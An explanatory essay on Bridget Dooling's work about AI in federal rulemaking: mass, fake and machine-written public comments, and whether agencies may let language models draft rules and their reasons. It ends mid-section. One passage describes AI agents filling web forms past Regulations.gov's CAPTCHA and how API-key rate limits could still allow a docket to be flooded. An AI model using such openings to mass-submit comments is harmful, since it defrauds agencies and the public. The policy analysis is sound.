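# Bridget Dooling on AI in Federal Rulemaking and White House Guidance

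## Dooling's career and how federal rules are made

Bridget C. E. Dooling is an American scholar of administrative law, which sets out how government agencies may act. She is an assistant professor of law at Ohio State University and previously spent more than ten years at the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Since 2021, she has also studied how artificial intelligence affects rulemaking, the process by which a federal agency issues, changes or repeals a regulation with the force of law. Some of this work concerns the comments that the public sends to agencies, which software can now write. Lately, more of it concerns the rules themselves and the reasons agencies publish with them.

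Her best-known claim is that a person who checks a machine's draft has not done the reasoning the law requires of an agency. People who want agencies to draft with AI often promise a "human in the loop", meaning that a person will check or approve the output. In the early 2026 essay *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling argued that this promise often amounts to a demotion, because it takes people out of "the driver's seat". "When it comes to reasoning, we can't outsource it," she had said in July 2025 at an event sponsored by George Washington University and the company Norm Ai, according to Government Executive's *Artificial intelligence could supercharge Trump's deregulatory push, but experts flag shortfalls* (2025). She does not object to every use of AI in government, and said at the same event that it makes sense for agencies to use AI to help ensure that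 companies follow existing rules.

To judge the claim, a reader needs to know who writes a federal rule, at what stage, and which parts of the writing the law requires. Dooling learned this while working as a reviewer and later wrote about it as a professor.

### From the White House to Ohio State

Dooling earned a business degree in 2001 and a law degree in 2006, according to her Ohio State University faculty biography, *Bridget C.E. Dooling*. She spent her government career at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) as an attorney, a senior policy analyst and a deputy chief. OIRA reviews significant draft regulations before agencies may publish them. It is part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues instructions to federal agencies, including the memoranda on how they may use AI.

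OIRA analysts review text that others have drafted, so Dooling spent a decade in a job similar to that of the "human in the loop" whose limits she now writes about. One large difference is that OIRA's review supplements an agency's own reasoning, and nobody offers it as a replacement.

She also worked with the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a small independent agency that studies administrative procedure and recommends improvements. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Advising ACUS*, Congress provided for the agency in a 1964 statute. ACUS's *Governance & Members* lists 101 seats in its voting assembly, held by a chairman, ten council members, fifty government members and forty members from outside government. Dooling was a special assistant at ACUS in 2010 and 2011, when she wrote a report on the legal issues of moving rulemaking online. She later represented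 OMB there for almost seven years and is now a nonvoting Senior Fellow.

After OIRA she became a research professor at the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center. She also served on the Biden-Harris transition's review teams for OMB and for the National Archives, whose Office of the Federal Register publishes proposed and final rules. By June 2021 she was working on two ACUS studies, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Bridget Dooling & Rachel Potter to Study Use of Contracts in Rulemaking* (2021). She was one of seven consultants on a project about mass, computer-generated and fraudulent comments. She and Rachel Augustine Potter, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, were also starting the first study of how agencies use contractors to make rules.

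Dooling's later argument about AI builds on her study of contractors with Potter, which did not cover AI. They surveyed the people who handle rulemaking at agencies and interviewed forty-five officials, contractors and experts. In *Rulemaking by Contract* (2022), they reported that contractors take part in almost every aspect of the process. In a follow-up article, *Regulatory Body Shops* (2024), they argued that relying heavily on contractors creates conflicts of interest that current law does not adequately address, weakens the agency's reasoning, and may erode its ability to write rules at all. They also warned that a rule made this way might violate the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that sets the basic rulemaking procedure, and might lose "Chevron deference", the courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court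 ended Chevron deference in 2024, so only the warning about the APA still applies. Dooling and Potter granted that some agencies use contractors because they lack staff, a problem that also arises with AI.

At Ohio State she teaches administrative law and the law of legislation and regulation. Her other research includes a series of articles with Kristin Hickman on OIRA's review of tax regulations, and work on the rules for methadone treatment.

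### One rule, from first draft to court

Congress has given the Department of Transportation power to set braking standards for heavy trucks, and a valid standard binds truck makers as a statute would. To create, amend or repeal one, the department must follow the APA unless another statute provides a different procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the steps, which lawyers call notice and comment. An administration that wants fewer rules therefore has to write new ones to repeal the old, and each typically takes about a year, which is much of the appeal of AI that drafts quickly.

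The department begins with a notice of proposed rulemaking. Under section 553 of the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, the notice must state the time, place and nature of the proceedings, the legal authority for the rule, and either the terms of the proposal or the subjects and issues it involves. In practice, the document has two main parts. The regulatory text contains the words that will bind truck makers. The preamble, which matters most to Dooling, gives the department's reasons. Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) lists these as the purpose of the action, why it is necessary and what effect it will have.

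In the textbook account, agency staff write both parts. Contractors may write some of the text, and industry groups may hand over language they would like to see. Readers of a rule do not usually know which employees worked on it or whether outside interests supplied the wording, as Dooling points out in the abstract of her newest paper, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). AI is another possible source of the text. This example uses the Transportation Department because reporters found in January 2026 that it planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini model. Dooling commented in Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* that a tool's ability to produce many words does not make them "a high-quality government decision".

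**White House review.** If the proposal is "significant", the department must send it to OIRA before publication. The requirement comes from the White House's *Executive Order 12866*, which President Clinton signed in 1993 to replace a similar order of President Reagan's from 1981. A rule is significant if it may:

- have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or materially harm the economy, a sector of it, jobs, the environment, public health or safety, or state, local or tribal governments;
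- create a serious inconsistency with another agency's action, or otherwise interfere with it;
- materially change how entitlements, grants, user fees or loan programs affect the budget, or alter their recipients' rights and duties;
- raise novel legal or policy issues.

A new braking standard for every heavy truck would very likely qualify. The department then gives OIRA the draft text, an explanation of why the rule is needed, and an assessment of its costs and benefits. For rules in the first group, it must also provide the underlying analysis, with numbers where feasible, and explain why it prefers the rule to the alternatives.

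OIRA normally has 90 days to review a draft rule. The director of OMB can extend the period once, by up to 30 days, and the head of the agency can also ask for an extension. OIRA circulates the draft to other agencies and White House offices, which suggest changes. Outsiders may ask for a meeting, which generally lasts no more than half an hour, according to Dudley's *Engaging in Regulation*. OIRA may also return the draft for further work, but it must explain in writing which provision of the order it relies on. The President, or the Vice President at the President's request, settles any dispute that OIRA's administrator cannot resolve.

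By the time the public sees a proposal, its wording may reflect the views of several offices that had no part in the first draft. After the rule is issued, the order requires the department to identify the substantive changes made since it submitted the draft and to say which ones OIRA suggested. OIRA must release the documents it exchanged with the department. This record starts only when the draft reaches OIRA, and the order does not require the department to disclose that a contractor or a language model wrote the version it submitted. A truck maker could not sue over a missing disclosure, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

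Until 2025, independent regulatory agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission issued significant rules without OIRA review. President Trump's Executive Order 14215 (Federal Register, 2025) extended the review to them. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's conduct of monetary policy but covers its supervision of financial institutions. OIRA's staff now read draft rules from nearly the whole federal government.

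**Publication and comments.** The department publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and opens a comment page on Regulations.gov. The APA entitles interested persons to submit "written data, views, or arguments". Section 553 sets no length for the comment period, but agencies typically allow at least 30 days, and Executive Order 12866 recommends at least 60 in most cases. This is the only stage where outsiders openly do the writing. A brake manufacturer may send test results, and a drivers' association may send a legal brief. A campaign may send the same letter thousands of times under different names, and a language model can now vary the wording of each copy.

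The department must then consider the comments and answer those that are "significant", a term used in the Congressional Research Service's 2021 edition of the same overview. Roughly, these are comments that raise a point that would call for a change in the rule if it were correct. One careful letter about stopping distances on wet roads can therefore require more work from the department than ten thousand postcards that raise no such point.

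Agency staff sort the comments and draft the answers, sometimes with contractors' help, and senior officials may see only a summary. Courts accept this within limits. An essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog cites a warning from the federal appeals court in Washington that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the decision-maker's duty to consider comments. The precedent helps Dooling because it places that duty on the person who decides. It also helps her opponents, because the warning concerns badly distorted summaries. An official who relies on an accurate summary seems to be within the law, and an agency could argue that the same is true when a machine writes it.

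If the department decides to issue a final rule, its staff revise the text and write a new preamble. Section 553 calls for only a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose, but a modern preamble must also include answers to comments and stand up to a lawsuit. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* lists a 2026 recommendation on how to write preambles with judicial review in mind. A significant final rule goes back to OIRA for another review. After a final rule is published, at least 30 days must normally pass before it takes effect.

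An agency can skip notice and comment for some kinds of documents, such as guidance that only interprets existing law. It can also skip the procedure when it finds "good cause", meaning that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, but it must publish that finding with a brief statement of its reasons.

The official who signs the braking rule has probably drafted little of it. Dooling accepts this. She regards a rule as the product of the whole agency and does not ask Cabinet secretaries to write preambles themselves. She distinguishes between drafting by the agency and drafting by anyone outside it, and she counts AI systems as outsiders. *Ghostwriting the Government* (Dooling 2025) gives the full argument for this distinction.

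Once the rule is final, a truck maker can challenge it in court. A court may set the rule aside if the department exceeded its authority, violated the Constitution, skipped a required procedure, or acted in a way that was "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under that last test, judges look for a rational link between the evidence, the agency's reasoning, and its decision, as an essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog explains. They rely mainly on the preamble, where they would see if the department had ignored the evidence on wet roads.

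It is much harder for a judge to see how the preamble was written. Courts apply a "presumption of regularity", so they assume that officials have done their jobs properly unless a challenger produces evidence to the contrary. A truck maker who suspects that software wrote the department's reasons would first need to know that the department used AI for this particular rule. Dooling writes in the abstract of her 2026 paper that agencies do not acknowledge such use rule by rule, and machine-written text can pass undetected. She concludes that the APA and current doctrine "may not be equipped to hold the line", even though she believes the law already forbids the practice. An agency could publish a well-written preamble that breaches the duty she describes and never be held accountable.

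### Main writings and talks on AI

- **2021–2022:** "Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments", from the ACUS project, with Steven Balla, Reeve Bull, Emily Hammond, Michael Herz, Michael Livermore and Beth Simone Noveck.
- **2023:** "Robotic Rulemaking", with Mark Febrizio, for the Brookings Institution.
- **July 2025:** Remarks on AI and reasoned decision-making at the George Washington University and Norm Ai event.
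- **2025–2026:** "Ghostwriting the Government", in volume 109 of the *Marquette Law Review*.
- **Early 2026:** "Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand", in a *Notice & Comment* symposium on AI and the APA.
- **September 2026:** "Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity", forthcoming in *Theoretical Inquiries in Law*.

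## Fake, mass and machine-written public comments

Dooling came to AI through her work on the comment process. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, she and six co-authors, among them Steven Balla and Michael Herz, wrote a report for ACUS on public comments. In 2019, the staff of a Senate subcommittee had described "abuses" of the process and faulted agencies for lacking policies to deal with them. Dooling and her co-authors were less alarmed, mostly because of what the law requires agencies to do with comments.

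### The ACUS study

In ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), they separated three problems that are easy to run together.

Mass comments are identical or nearly identical letters that a campaign gets its supporters to send. The problems they cause are mainly practical, since staff have to process them all and many senders misunderstand what a comment is for. Malattributed comments (Herz's term) carry the name of someone who did not send them. Sending one may be a crime, and may also mislead the agency and harm the person named. Computer-generated comments raise a question about the APA, which gives "interested persons" the right to comment and does not mention software. Agencies also find it hard to tell these comments from human-written ones. A single comment can belong to all three groups.

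The evidence was modest. In the summer and fall of 2020, the authors interviewed staff at four agencies: the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the Department of Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They also interviewed officials at the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Regulations.gov, and consulted a panel of technical experts. They acknowledged that the interviews were not a random or representative sample. Such interviews can show how much work the comments make for the people who sort them, but they are a poor way to detect deception, since an official who believed a fake comment would not know to mention it.

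The journal version, *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), concluded that such comments "do not represent a crisis for the regulatory state at this time". Its authors knew of no evidence of widespread substantive harm, either in particular rules or in the system as a whole. They still wanted agencies to adopt better tools and procedures, because the comments use up staff time and can damage public trust in a rule.

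### Twenty-two million comments on net neutrality

The FCC's 2017 proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike, drew almost 22 million comments by the deadline and another three million later. Only about 6% were unique. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments entered the docket in the same second. New York's attorney general found that 9.3 million comments used false identities, and that one submitter sent more than seven million of those.

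The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary* (2024) of a workshop on generative AI gives a larger number for the attorney general's count of inauthentic comments, 18 million or more. That total also includes comments from the other side of the dispute, where telecom companies had hired firms that used the names of fake and dead people, according to Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023).

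Comments are not counted like votes, and an agency has to answer a significant point only once, however many people make it. Seven million comments from one submitter therefore add, at most, one submitter's arguments. This is the main reason the ACUS report found no crisis.

The argument does more to defend the agency's decision than to reduce its staff's work. Six percent of 22 million comments is still about 1.3 million different texts, and someone has to check whether any of them makes a new point.

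The FCC's own choices had also made it unusually vulnerable to mass and fake comments. It ran its own comment system and read the APA as favoring accepting every comment, even apparent spam, and displaying it immediately. It was reluctant to use a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. Participants in the GW workshop contrasted this with Regulations.gov, which adopted CAPTCHAs and limits on automated submission and has not had a surge of comments on that scale.

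### Should the numbers count?

Most scholars accept that agencies should weigh the information in comments and ignore how many there are. Dooling and her co-author Mark Febrizio later named one "notable exception", Nina Mendelson, a law professor at the University of Michigan. Mendelson has argued since well before ChatGPT that many regulatory decisions depend on values as well as facts, and that agencies too readily set aside mass comments about values. For example, engineers can tell the Transportation Department how much a new brake shortens a truck's stopping distance, but they have no special authority on how much the public should pay for that improvement. Mendelson thinks a large and consistent response deserves a serious answer, though she does not want agencies to treat comments as a binding vote.

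Dooling and Febrizio reply that commenters are not a representative sample of the public, and that the laws governing most rules do not call for public opinion and often do not allow agencies to use it. This is a strong argument against treating the number of comments as a poll, but a weaker one against Mendelson's more modest request that agencies engage with the values expressed in the letters. Fake comments hurt Mendelson's position more than Dooling's, because a report that 50,000 people object is worthless if those people do not exist, while an argument about wet roads is just as good under a false name.

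Randolph May started from the same premise as Dooling but wanted to go further. May leads the Free State Foundation, a think tank, and is a Senior Fellow of ACUS. He generally supported the recommendation on these comments that ACUS adopted in June 2021, but added a separate statement. He blamed the flood of net neutrality comments on a mistaken belief that rulemaking is a "plebiscite", and hoped ACUS would study whether to curb mass, computer-generated form comments altogether. A curb would save staff time, but it would also turn away real people who used a template. Agencies would also need a way to recognize form letters, which became much harder in 2022.

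### What language models changed

Dooling and Febrizio returned to the question in Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* (2023), a few months after ChatGPT's release. They began with how chatbots could help the public comment. Most people have never seen a professional comment and would not know how to write one, which leaves commenting to organized interests. A parent could now ask a chatbot for a comment supporting a proposed fireworks rule on the grounds that fireworks frighten small children and pets, and get a clear, well-organized one.

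The detail about children and pets matters because it gives the model the commenter's own reasons. When Dooling and Febrizio asked ChatGPT only for several paragraphs objecting to a Labor Department proposal, the result resembled a letter from a mass campaign, and when they asked for a supportive comment, it quickly produced the opposite argument. The model can help a novice put her own reasons into the form of a comment, but if she also asks it for the reasons, she may end up sending something close to a form letter.

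The same tool can reword a campaign's letter for every sender. Agencies cope with mass comments by using software that groups similar texts, so that staff can read one copy and set the rest aside. The savings are large. The EPA's 2026 proposal on which waters federal law protects drew 121,798 comments, of which the agency had posted 2,095, as Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, report. Much of the gap probably comes from 47 campaigns, each represented by a single record. If every supporter of those campaigns had sent a differently worded letter, software that compares wording would have been far less use. Dooling and Febrizio saw that advocates who wanted to "gum up the works" might find this attractive. (Agencies can answer with language models that group comments by meaning.)

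They also worried about invented evidence. Most fake comments in 2017 expressed a preference, which an agency can ignore with little loss, but a language model can produce a plausible technical comment with made-up data. Dooling and Febrizio pointed out that people could always send agencies false information, that staff work hard to check what they receive, and that courts can catch some of what staff miss. These points are fair, but the first two are reassuring only if the number of claims to check stays manageable.

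Their most interesting worry was a pooling equilibrium, the game theory term for a situation in which good and bad cases look alike and so get the same treatment. The standard example is an insurer that cannot tell careful customers from careless ones and charges everybody the same price. If a docket contains 100 detailed comments from people with real experience and ten that somebody invented, an official can believe every detailed comment and be right ten times out of eleven. If inventing comments comes to take almost no effort and the ten become a thousand, the same official will be wrong ten times out of eleven, and may reasonably start to discount all detailed comments, including the 100 honest ones.

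Before language models, the effort of writing a detailed comment helped agencies sort the comments they received. Dooling and Febrizio noted that the APA does not permit an agency to dismiss all comments as possible fakes, and they did not predict that agencies would stop listening. Still, an official can consider a comment and give it little weight. Testimony that staff cannot easily check would probably lose the most weight. A driver who describes losing control on a wet road has only that description to offer, while a manufacturer can attach test results and answer questions about them.

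Dooling and Febrizio doubted that AI-writing detectors would help. Detectors can be inaccurate. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) reviews research in which paraphrasing and translation defeated them, and in which they wrongly flagged some groups of writers more than others. Even a correct flag would not by itself disqualify a comment, because the APA requires only that the commenter be a "person", and someone who submits a letter drafted by ChatGPT is still a person. An agency could read flagged comments with more suspicion, but Dooling and Febrizio were not convinced that this would be "reasoned or fair". They seem right, because a detector would flag the parent with the fireworks comment but not a paid campaigner who wrote false claims by hand.

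### Limits on submission

Dooling and Febrizio were more confident that bots could not overwhelm Regulations.gov itself. The site's web form has a CAPTCHA, and organizations that want to submit comments in bulk must use a separate automated channel that requires a key from GSA. Each key allows up to 50 comments a minute and 500 an hour.

The hourly limit allows 12,000 comments a day. At that rate, submitting 22 million comments with one key would take about five years, and submitting the 75,000 that reached the FCC in one second would take more than six days.

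In August 2026, GSA still listed the same limits and said it could not raise them on request, although a key holder may ask for one extra key without another identity check. Applicants must give an organization's name, address and tax number, and certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the comments come from real people. Some of these controls date from March 2018, when the program began requiring approval for each account and allowing only one per organization, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *In the wake of fraudulent comments, Regulations.gov revises API policy* (2018).

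At the speed limit, one key would need about five years to submit 22 million comments, but 31 keys could do it within a 60-day comment period. Sixteen organizations with two keys each would be enough. GSA might well notice and shut the keys off, so the protection depends on its identity checks at least as much as on the speed limit. Far fewer comments could also cause trouble. The White House's 2026 proposal on federal grants was a national story and had 164,654 posted comments. A single key could submit 720,000 in 60 days, more than four times as many.

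Dooling and Febrizio's argument about the CAPTCHA on Regulations.gov has held up less well. They reasoned that it would force a spammer to submit comments by hand, but they were describing a version of ChatGPT that had no internet connection. AI agents can now browse websites and fill in forms, so the work no longer has to be manual. It is unclear how many of these agents the CAPTCHA stops.

OIRA was more concerned about the volume of comments. In his 2023 order on regulatory review, President Biden had asked the office to consider tools to address mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. Bogardus (2024), in *White House rules boss steps up guardrails for AI*, reported that OIRA's administrator, Richard Revesz, saw a risk of "operational challenges" when comments are both numerous and computer-generated. Revesz agreed with Dooling and Febrizio that AI could help first-time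 commenters, and said OIRA was working with GSA on more checks when comments are submitted.

No such check would stop 100,000 real supporters from each sending a different, substantive letter that software helped them write, a case that gave Dooling and Febrizio "some pause". The letters would not be fake or break any of GSA's terms, and the agency would still have to work through them.

### Campaigns since 2025

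Large dockets are becoming more common. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) counts the comments agencies published on Regulations.gov. The yearly average for rulemaking rose from about 279,000 in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million in 2016–2025, and a small number of dockets account for most of it. A docket still rarely reaches 100,000 comments, and the 19.77 million in the paper's whole collection are fewer than the FCC received on net neutrality alone. These averages cannot show how much of the growth comes from AI.

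Until September 2026, people could inflate a federal rule's comment count without using AI. Anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad tried it, and a docket's count went from 310 to over a million by the next day. The count for the grants proposal stood at 496,606, three times the number of comments posted, and reporters cited half a million. GSA has since removed the question from the form. The episode supports Dooling's view that totals are a bad guide, but it also shows that false totals can still shape what the public believes about a rule, a harm listed in the 2021 ACUS report.

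Cases from outside federal rulemaking are more worrying, though AI's role in them is often unclear. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality board voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation. That headline overstates the evidence, and CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* Agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and heard back from five, three of whom knew nothing about the letters. The board also had other reasons to hesitate, including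 opposition from almost 40 local governments and a federal prosecutor's threat to sue.

A British case looks bigger but is less relevant. The health department identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping as the work of bots. These responses consisted of multiple-choice answers with no written text, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), although some coverage attributed them to AI bots. The department excluded them, and nobody has identified the sender. They could have distorted the result only because the consultation reported percentages for and against.

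The evidence of AI-written text is better in the Netherlands. In June 2026, the Dutch investigative program Pointer reported that Philip Morris had used AI to flood a consultation on the European Union's tobacco law. The campaign group Generation Without Tobacco says in *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* that a large majority of the Dutch parliament condemned the campaign. In the United States, Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026) describes a similar tactic in a corporate merger.

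None of these campaigns targeted a federal rule, so they are limited as evidence against Dooling's argument. The California board includes elected members, who have good reason to care how many constituents seem angry. A federal agency has to defend its decision in court with reasons, and the fact that 20,000 people objected is rarely one of them. Her argument is strongest where officials behave as the law assumes. But federal agencies also have political leaders, and a large number of letters might affect whether they pursue a rule at all, even if the rule's preamble never mentions it.

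ACUS has returned to the subject with a study of how agencies process comments. It sought consultants for the study in April 2026, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), and asked the public for information in October. The interviews behind the 2021 finding took place two years before ChatGPT, and ACUS can use the new study to ask agency staff the same questions again.

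## Whether agencies may let AI write their rules

Agencies can also use language models to read comments, answer them and draft the rule. In 2023, Dooling and Febrizio saw a good deal of promise in this, but Dooling has since become more cautious.

### From promise to warning

Dooling and Febrizio's essay for Brookings described how a language model could summarize the comments on a proposal, sort them into categories the agency had chosen, and group similar ones. Staff would then outline their responses, and the model would turn the outline into prose in the style of the Federal Register. An agency could also train a model further on its own documents. The EPA's air office, for instance, could use its past responses to comments and material on the Clean Air Act. Dooling and Febrizio thought the tools would work best for people who knew the subject and could check the output.

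In this workflow, staff decide what to say and the model writes it. Even so, the essay noted a tension between this workflow and the usual view of who should do the government's "thinking work", a question that had already come up in Dooling's research with Potter.

Dooling and Potter saw little risk in contractors who do administrative tasks or supply a single piece of technical expertise. They worried about "regulatory body shops", whose employees work inside an agency much like its own staff. A contractor who hopes to keep the contract has reason to please the agency's leaders, and may be slower than a civil servant to point out a weak argument.

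Christopher Walker's 2023 review on Jotwell describes another of Dooling and Potter's worries, the "doom loop". A short-staffed agency hires contractors to fill the gap temporarily, rules keep coming out on time, and nobody outside notices that the agency is losing the ability to write them. Dooling and Potter suggested that Congress or OMB consider making rule drafting "inherently governmental", which would reserve it for agency staff. OMB already treats drafting legislation that way.

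The doom loop applies to AI almost unchanged. The loyalty concern is less clear, because a model has no contract to renew, although the company selling it does. Dooling and Febrizio left open whether a model would be more or less biased than a contractor, and noted that its training data might lead it to favor the status quo.

By July 2025, Dooling wanted agencies to delegate less to AI. *A CFTC Commissioner's and Legal Scholar's Perspectives on AI and Regulatory Accountability* (Gundani, 2025) summarizes her keynote at the George Washington University event. She accepted software that removes duplicate comments, but cautioned against letting AI summarize or triage comments. A model used to pick out "representative" or "important" comments may miss dissent, such as the one letter about wet roads.

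The warning about summaries is stricter than the 2023 essay, and it seems less compelling given how people used to do the job. Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors would photocopy comments, cut them apart and sort the pieces. That resembles the administrative work that Dooling and Potter considered low-risk, and it is hard to see why it should become riskier when software does it well. Triage is different, because deciding that a comment does not matter is part of deciding the rule.

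Dooling still accepts many uses of AI in government. In the keynote she granted that AI is good at finding patterns, planning routes and monitoring communications. She had no objection to automatic fines for yes-or-no violations such as speeding, though she asked what people lose when a government action has no human signature. Automated audits of simple tax returns seemed acceptable to her, but harder to defend as the returns grew more complex. Analytics could also help an agency find rules worth repealing, but the agency would still have to reason through the repeal. She told ProPublica in January 2026 that "it would make sense to try" the tools for drafting rules, with a lot of skepticism.

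### The argument of "Ghostwriting the Government"

"Ghostwriting the Government", in the *Marquette Law Review*, is Dooling's fullest account of how far agencies may go in letting AI write their rules. She defines ghostwriting as preparing material that someone else will issue under their own name. For example, a politician uses a speechwriter, a student buys a term paper, or a suitor asks a poet for a love letter. Organizations do it every day when staff draft documents for their superiors to sign. Most people forgive the politician but not the student, because the student was supposed to do the thinking. Dooling argues that some government officials, like the student, are supposed to do the thinking themselves.

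Dooling starts by comparing the legal duties of Congress, judges and regulators to explain their decisions. Congress can pass a statute without explaining it. Judges usually explain their decisions, but Dooling found that the law does not always require them to. Regulators have the strongest legal duty of the three, because the APA and the court decisions interpreting it require them to give written reasons. She had expected judges to have the strongest duty.

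"If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking," Dooling writes. Judges sometimes find that a decision that seemed right "won't write" because setting down the reasons exposes a problem with them. Similarly, an agency engineer who has to explain why a braking standard is strict enough may discover while writing that all the tests took place on dry roads. Legal scholars had taken up this subject well before language models; Oldfather's *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (2008), for example, examined it in judges.

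She concludes from these two steps that an official who has a duty to give reasons breaches it by having an outsider write them. Editing the outsider's draft does not cure the breach, because an editor, especially a busy one, is tempted to accept the draft's framing and will correct its sentences without asking whether it addresses the right problem. Agencies therefore may not outsource preambles or regulatory analysis to stakeholders, contractors or machines.

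The step about writing does not by itself support so strong a conclusion. Skipping the writing makes it easy to skip the thinking, but some people will think anyway. In the 2023 workflow, staff read the comments, settled on an answer to each one and outlined it before the model wrote anything, so they may have reasoned with great care. Under the 2025 theory they still seem to breach their duty, because a machine wrote the reasons, and it is not obvious what the public has lost. Dooling could answer that full sentences would expose gaps that an outline hides. That is often true, but how often is an empirical question, and a study of agency staff would be better evidence than the judges' experience she offers.

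### "Use case" and "human in the loop"

In her 2026 symposium essay, Dooling discusses two phrases that she thinks make bad proposals sound safe. One is "use case", which comes from software development. In his 1992 textbook, Ivar Jacobson told developers to ask users what they wanted and to build that. A use case is therefore a goal or a request, and calling something a use case does not make it a good idea. Dooling also asks whether the users of a rulemaking system are the staff who type the prompts, the political leaders who want the rule, or the public that has to live with it. She doubts that any member of the public asked the Transportation Department to write safety rules with Gemini.

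Dooling lists some proposed uses of AI, from least to most ambitious. Software could find regulations that cite repealed statutes, suggest changes to a preamble that people wrote, produce a first draft for people to refine, or write the whole rule and leave people to give it a cursory check. She does not say which of these uses she would accept, but her theory implies that agencies could let AI suggest changes to a human draft but not write the first draft.

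Supporters of the more ambitious uses of AI usually promise to keep a "human in the loop". Dooling's example is a 2025 plan from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The plan promised human review but allowed lawyers 30 minutes for each proposed and final rule. She would rather let "algorithms into our loop, not the other way around".

Few of the scholars who reply to her would defend 30 minutes. Letting AI write rules can also mean that people check a draft for weeks, and Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, makes the best case for that approach in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). Ascher argues that agencies should treat a model like a junior employee, whose work can be useful but always needs real review. In Ascher's view, an agency should generate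 no more text than its staff have time to check, and should avoid AI wherever checking takes as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can easily verify a model's claim that a rule fits one court decision, but not its claim that the rule fits every relevant decision.

Ascher considers using AI to read comments a borderline case, since the only sure way to check a summary of 10,000 comments is to read them. He suggests that agencies run models on old dockets and compare the results with what staff found at the time. This is a practical answer to Dooling's worry about missed dissent, provided the staff caught the dissent themselves.

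### Why staff may draft and a model may not

Ascher quotes Dooling's line about skipping the writing and accepts that the risk is real. He adds that none of these risks is entirely new, because senior officials have always relied on fallible subordinates. The Secretary of Transportation, for example, signs a braking rule that others framed and is tempted to accept their framing. Dooling therefore needs to explain why this is a breach when a model wrote the draft but not when an engineer did.

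Dooling's view of a rule as the whole agency's work supplies an answer. Somebody at the department has thought about wet roads even if the Secretary has not, but it is possible that nobody has when a model writes the preamble.

This argument works for AI but fits less well with Dooling's treatment of contractors. A contractor who spends six months on a preamble has certainly done some thinking, as has a trade association that supplies a draft. The objection to them is that they serve interests other than the agency's. Dooling groups them with machines as outsiders, but the objection to machines is that nobody has done the thinking, which an agency could remedy. If an agency engineer spends a month testing each claim in a model's draft against the record and rewrites half of it, someone at the agency has done a great deal of thinking. The draft's framing might still constrain her, depending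 on the engineer and the circumstances of the review. Ascher gives some reason to worry about this, because people tend to defer to fluent, confident machine output, a habit known as automation bias.

In *Ticking the Boxes*, Tara Aida, a Harvard Law School graduate, offers a better reason to prefer staff. An employee ordered to rebut a critical comment may develop doubts while drafting and say so, but a model will not. Aida compares a prompt that asks for a response to each comment with one that tells the model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". With the second prompt, the agency has decided the outcome before anyone reads a comment, yet the published responses may still look unusually thorough.

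DOGE staff set a loose precedent in 2025 when they had ChatGPT judge whether humanities grants counted as diversity programs, with each answer under 120 characters. At the panel that Government Executive covered, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that officials could discard comments mentioning race or gender just as easily.

Prompts can also draw out objections. Ascher recommends telling models to raise the strongest ones before they reach a conclusion, and reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when told to be candid, generally declined to make legal arguments that were plainly wrong. He would also show reviewers the prompts used for each draft. These measures help agencies that want to hear objections, but Aida is concerned about agencies that do not.

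Aida acknowledges that human drafters are not always open-minded either. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that in roughly two-thirds of the places where agencies cited comments, they made no accompanying change to the binding text. An agency may have good reasons to keep its text, so this finding does not measure stubbornness, but it does mean that a model that usually defends the proposal would not look very different from current practice.

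### Does the APA require a person to reason?

A court would ask what the statute requires, and the statute does not mention AI. It could be read to require only adequate reasons, since the soundness of an explanation does not depend on who wrote it.

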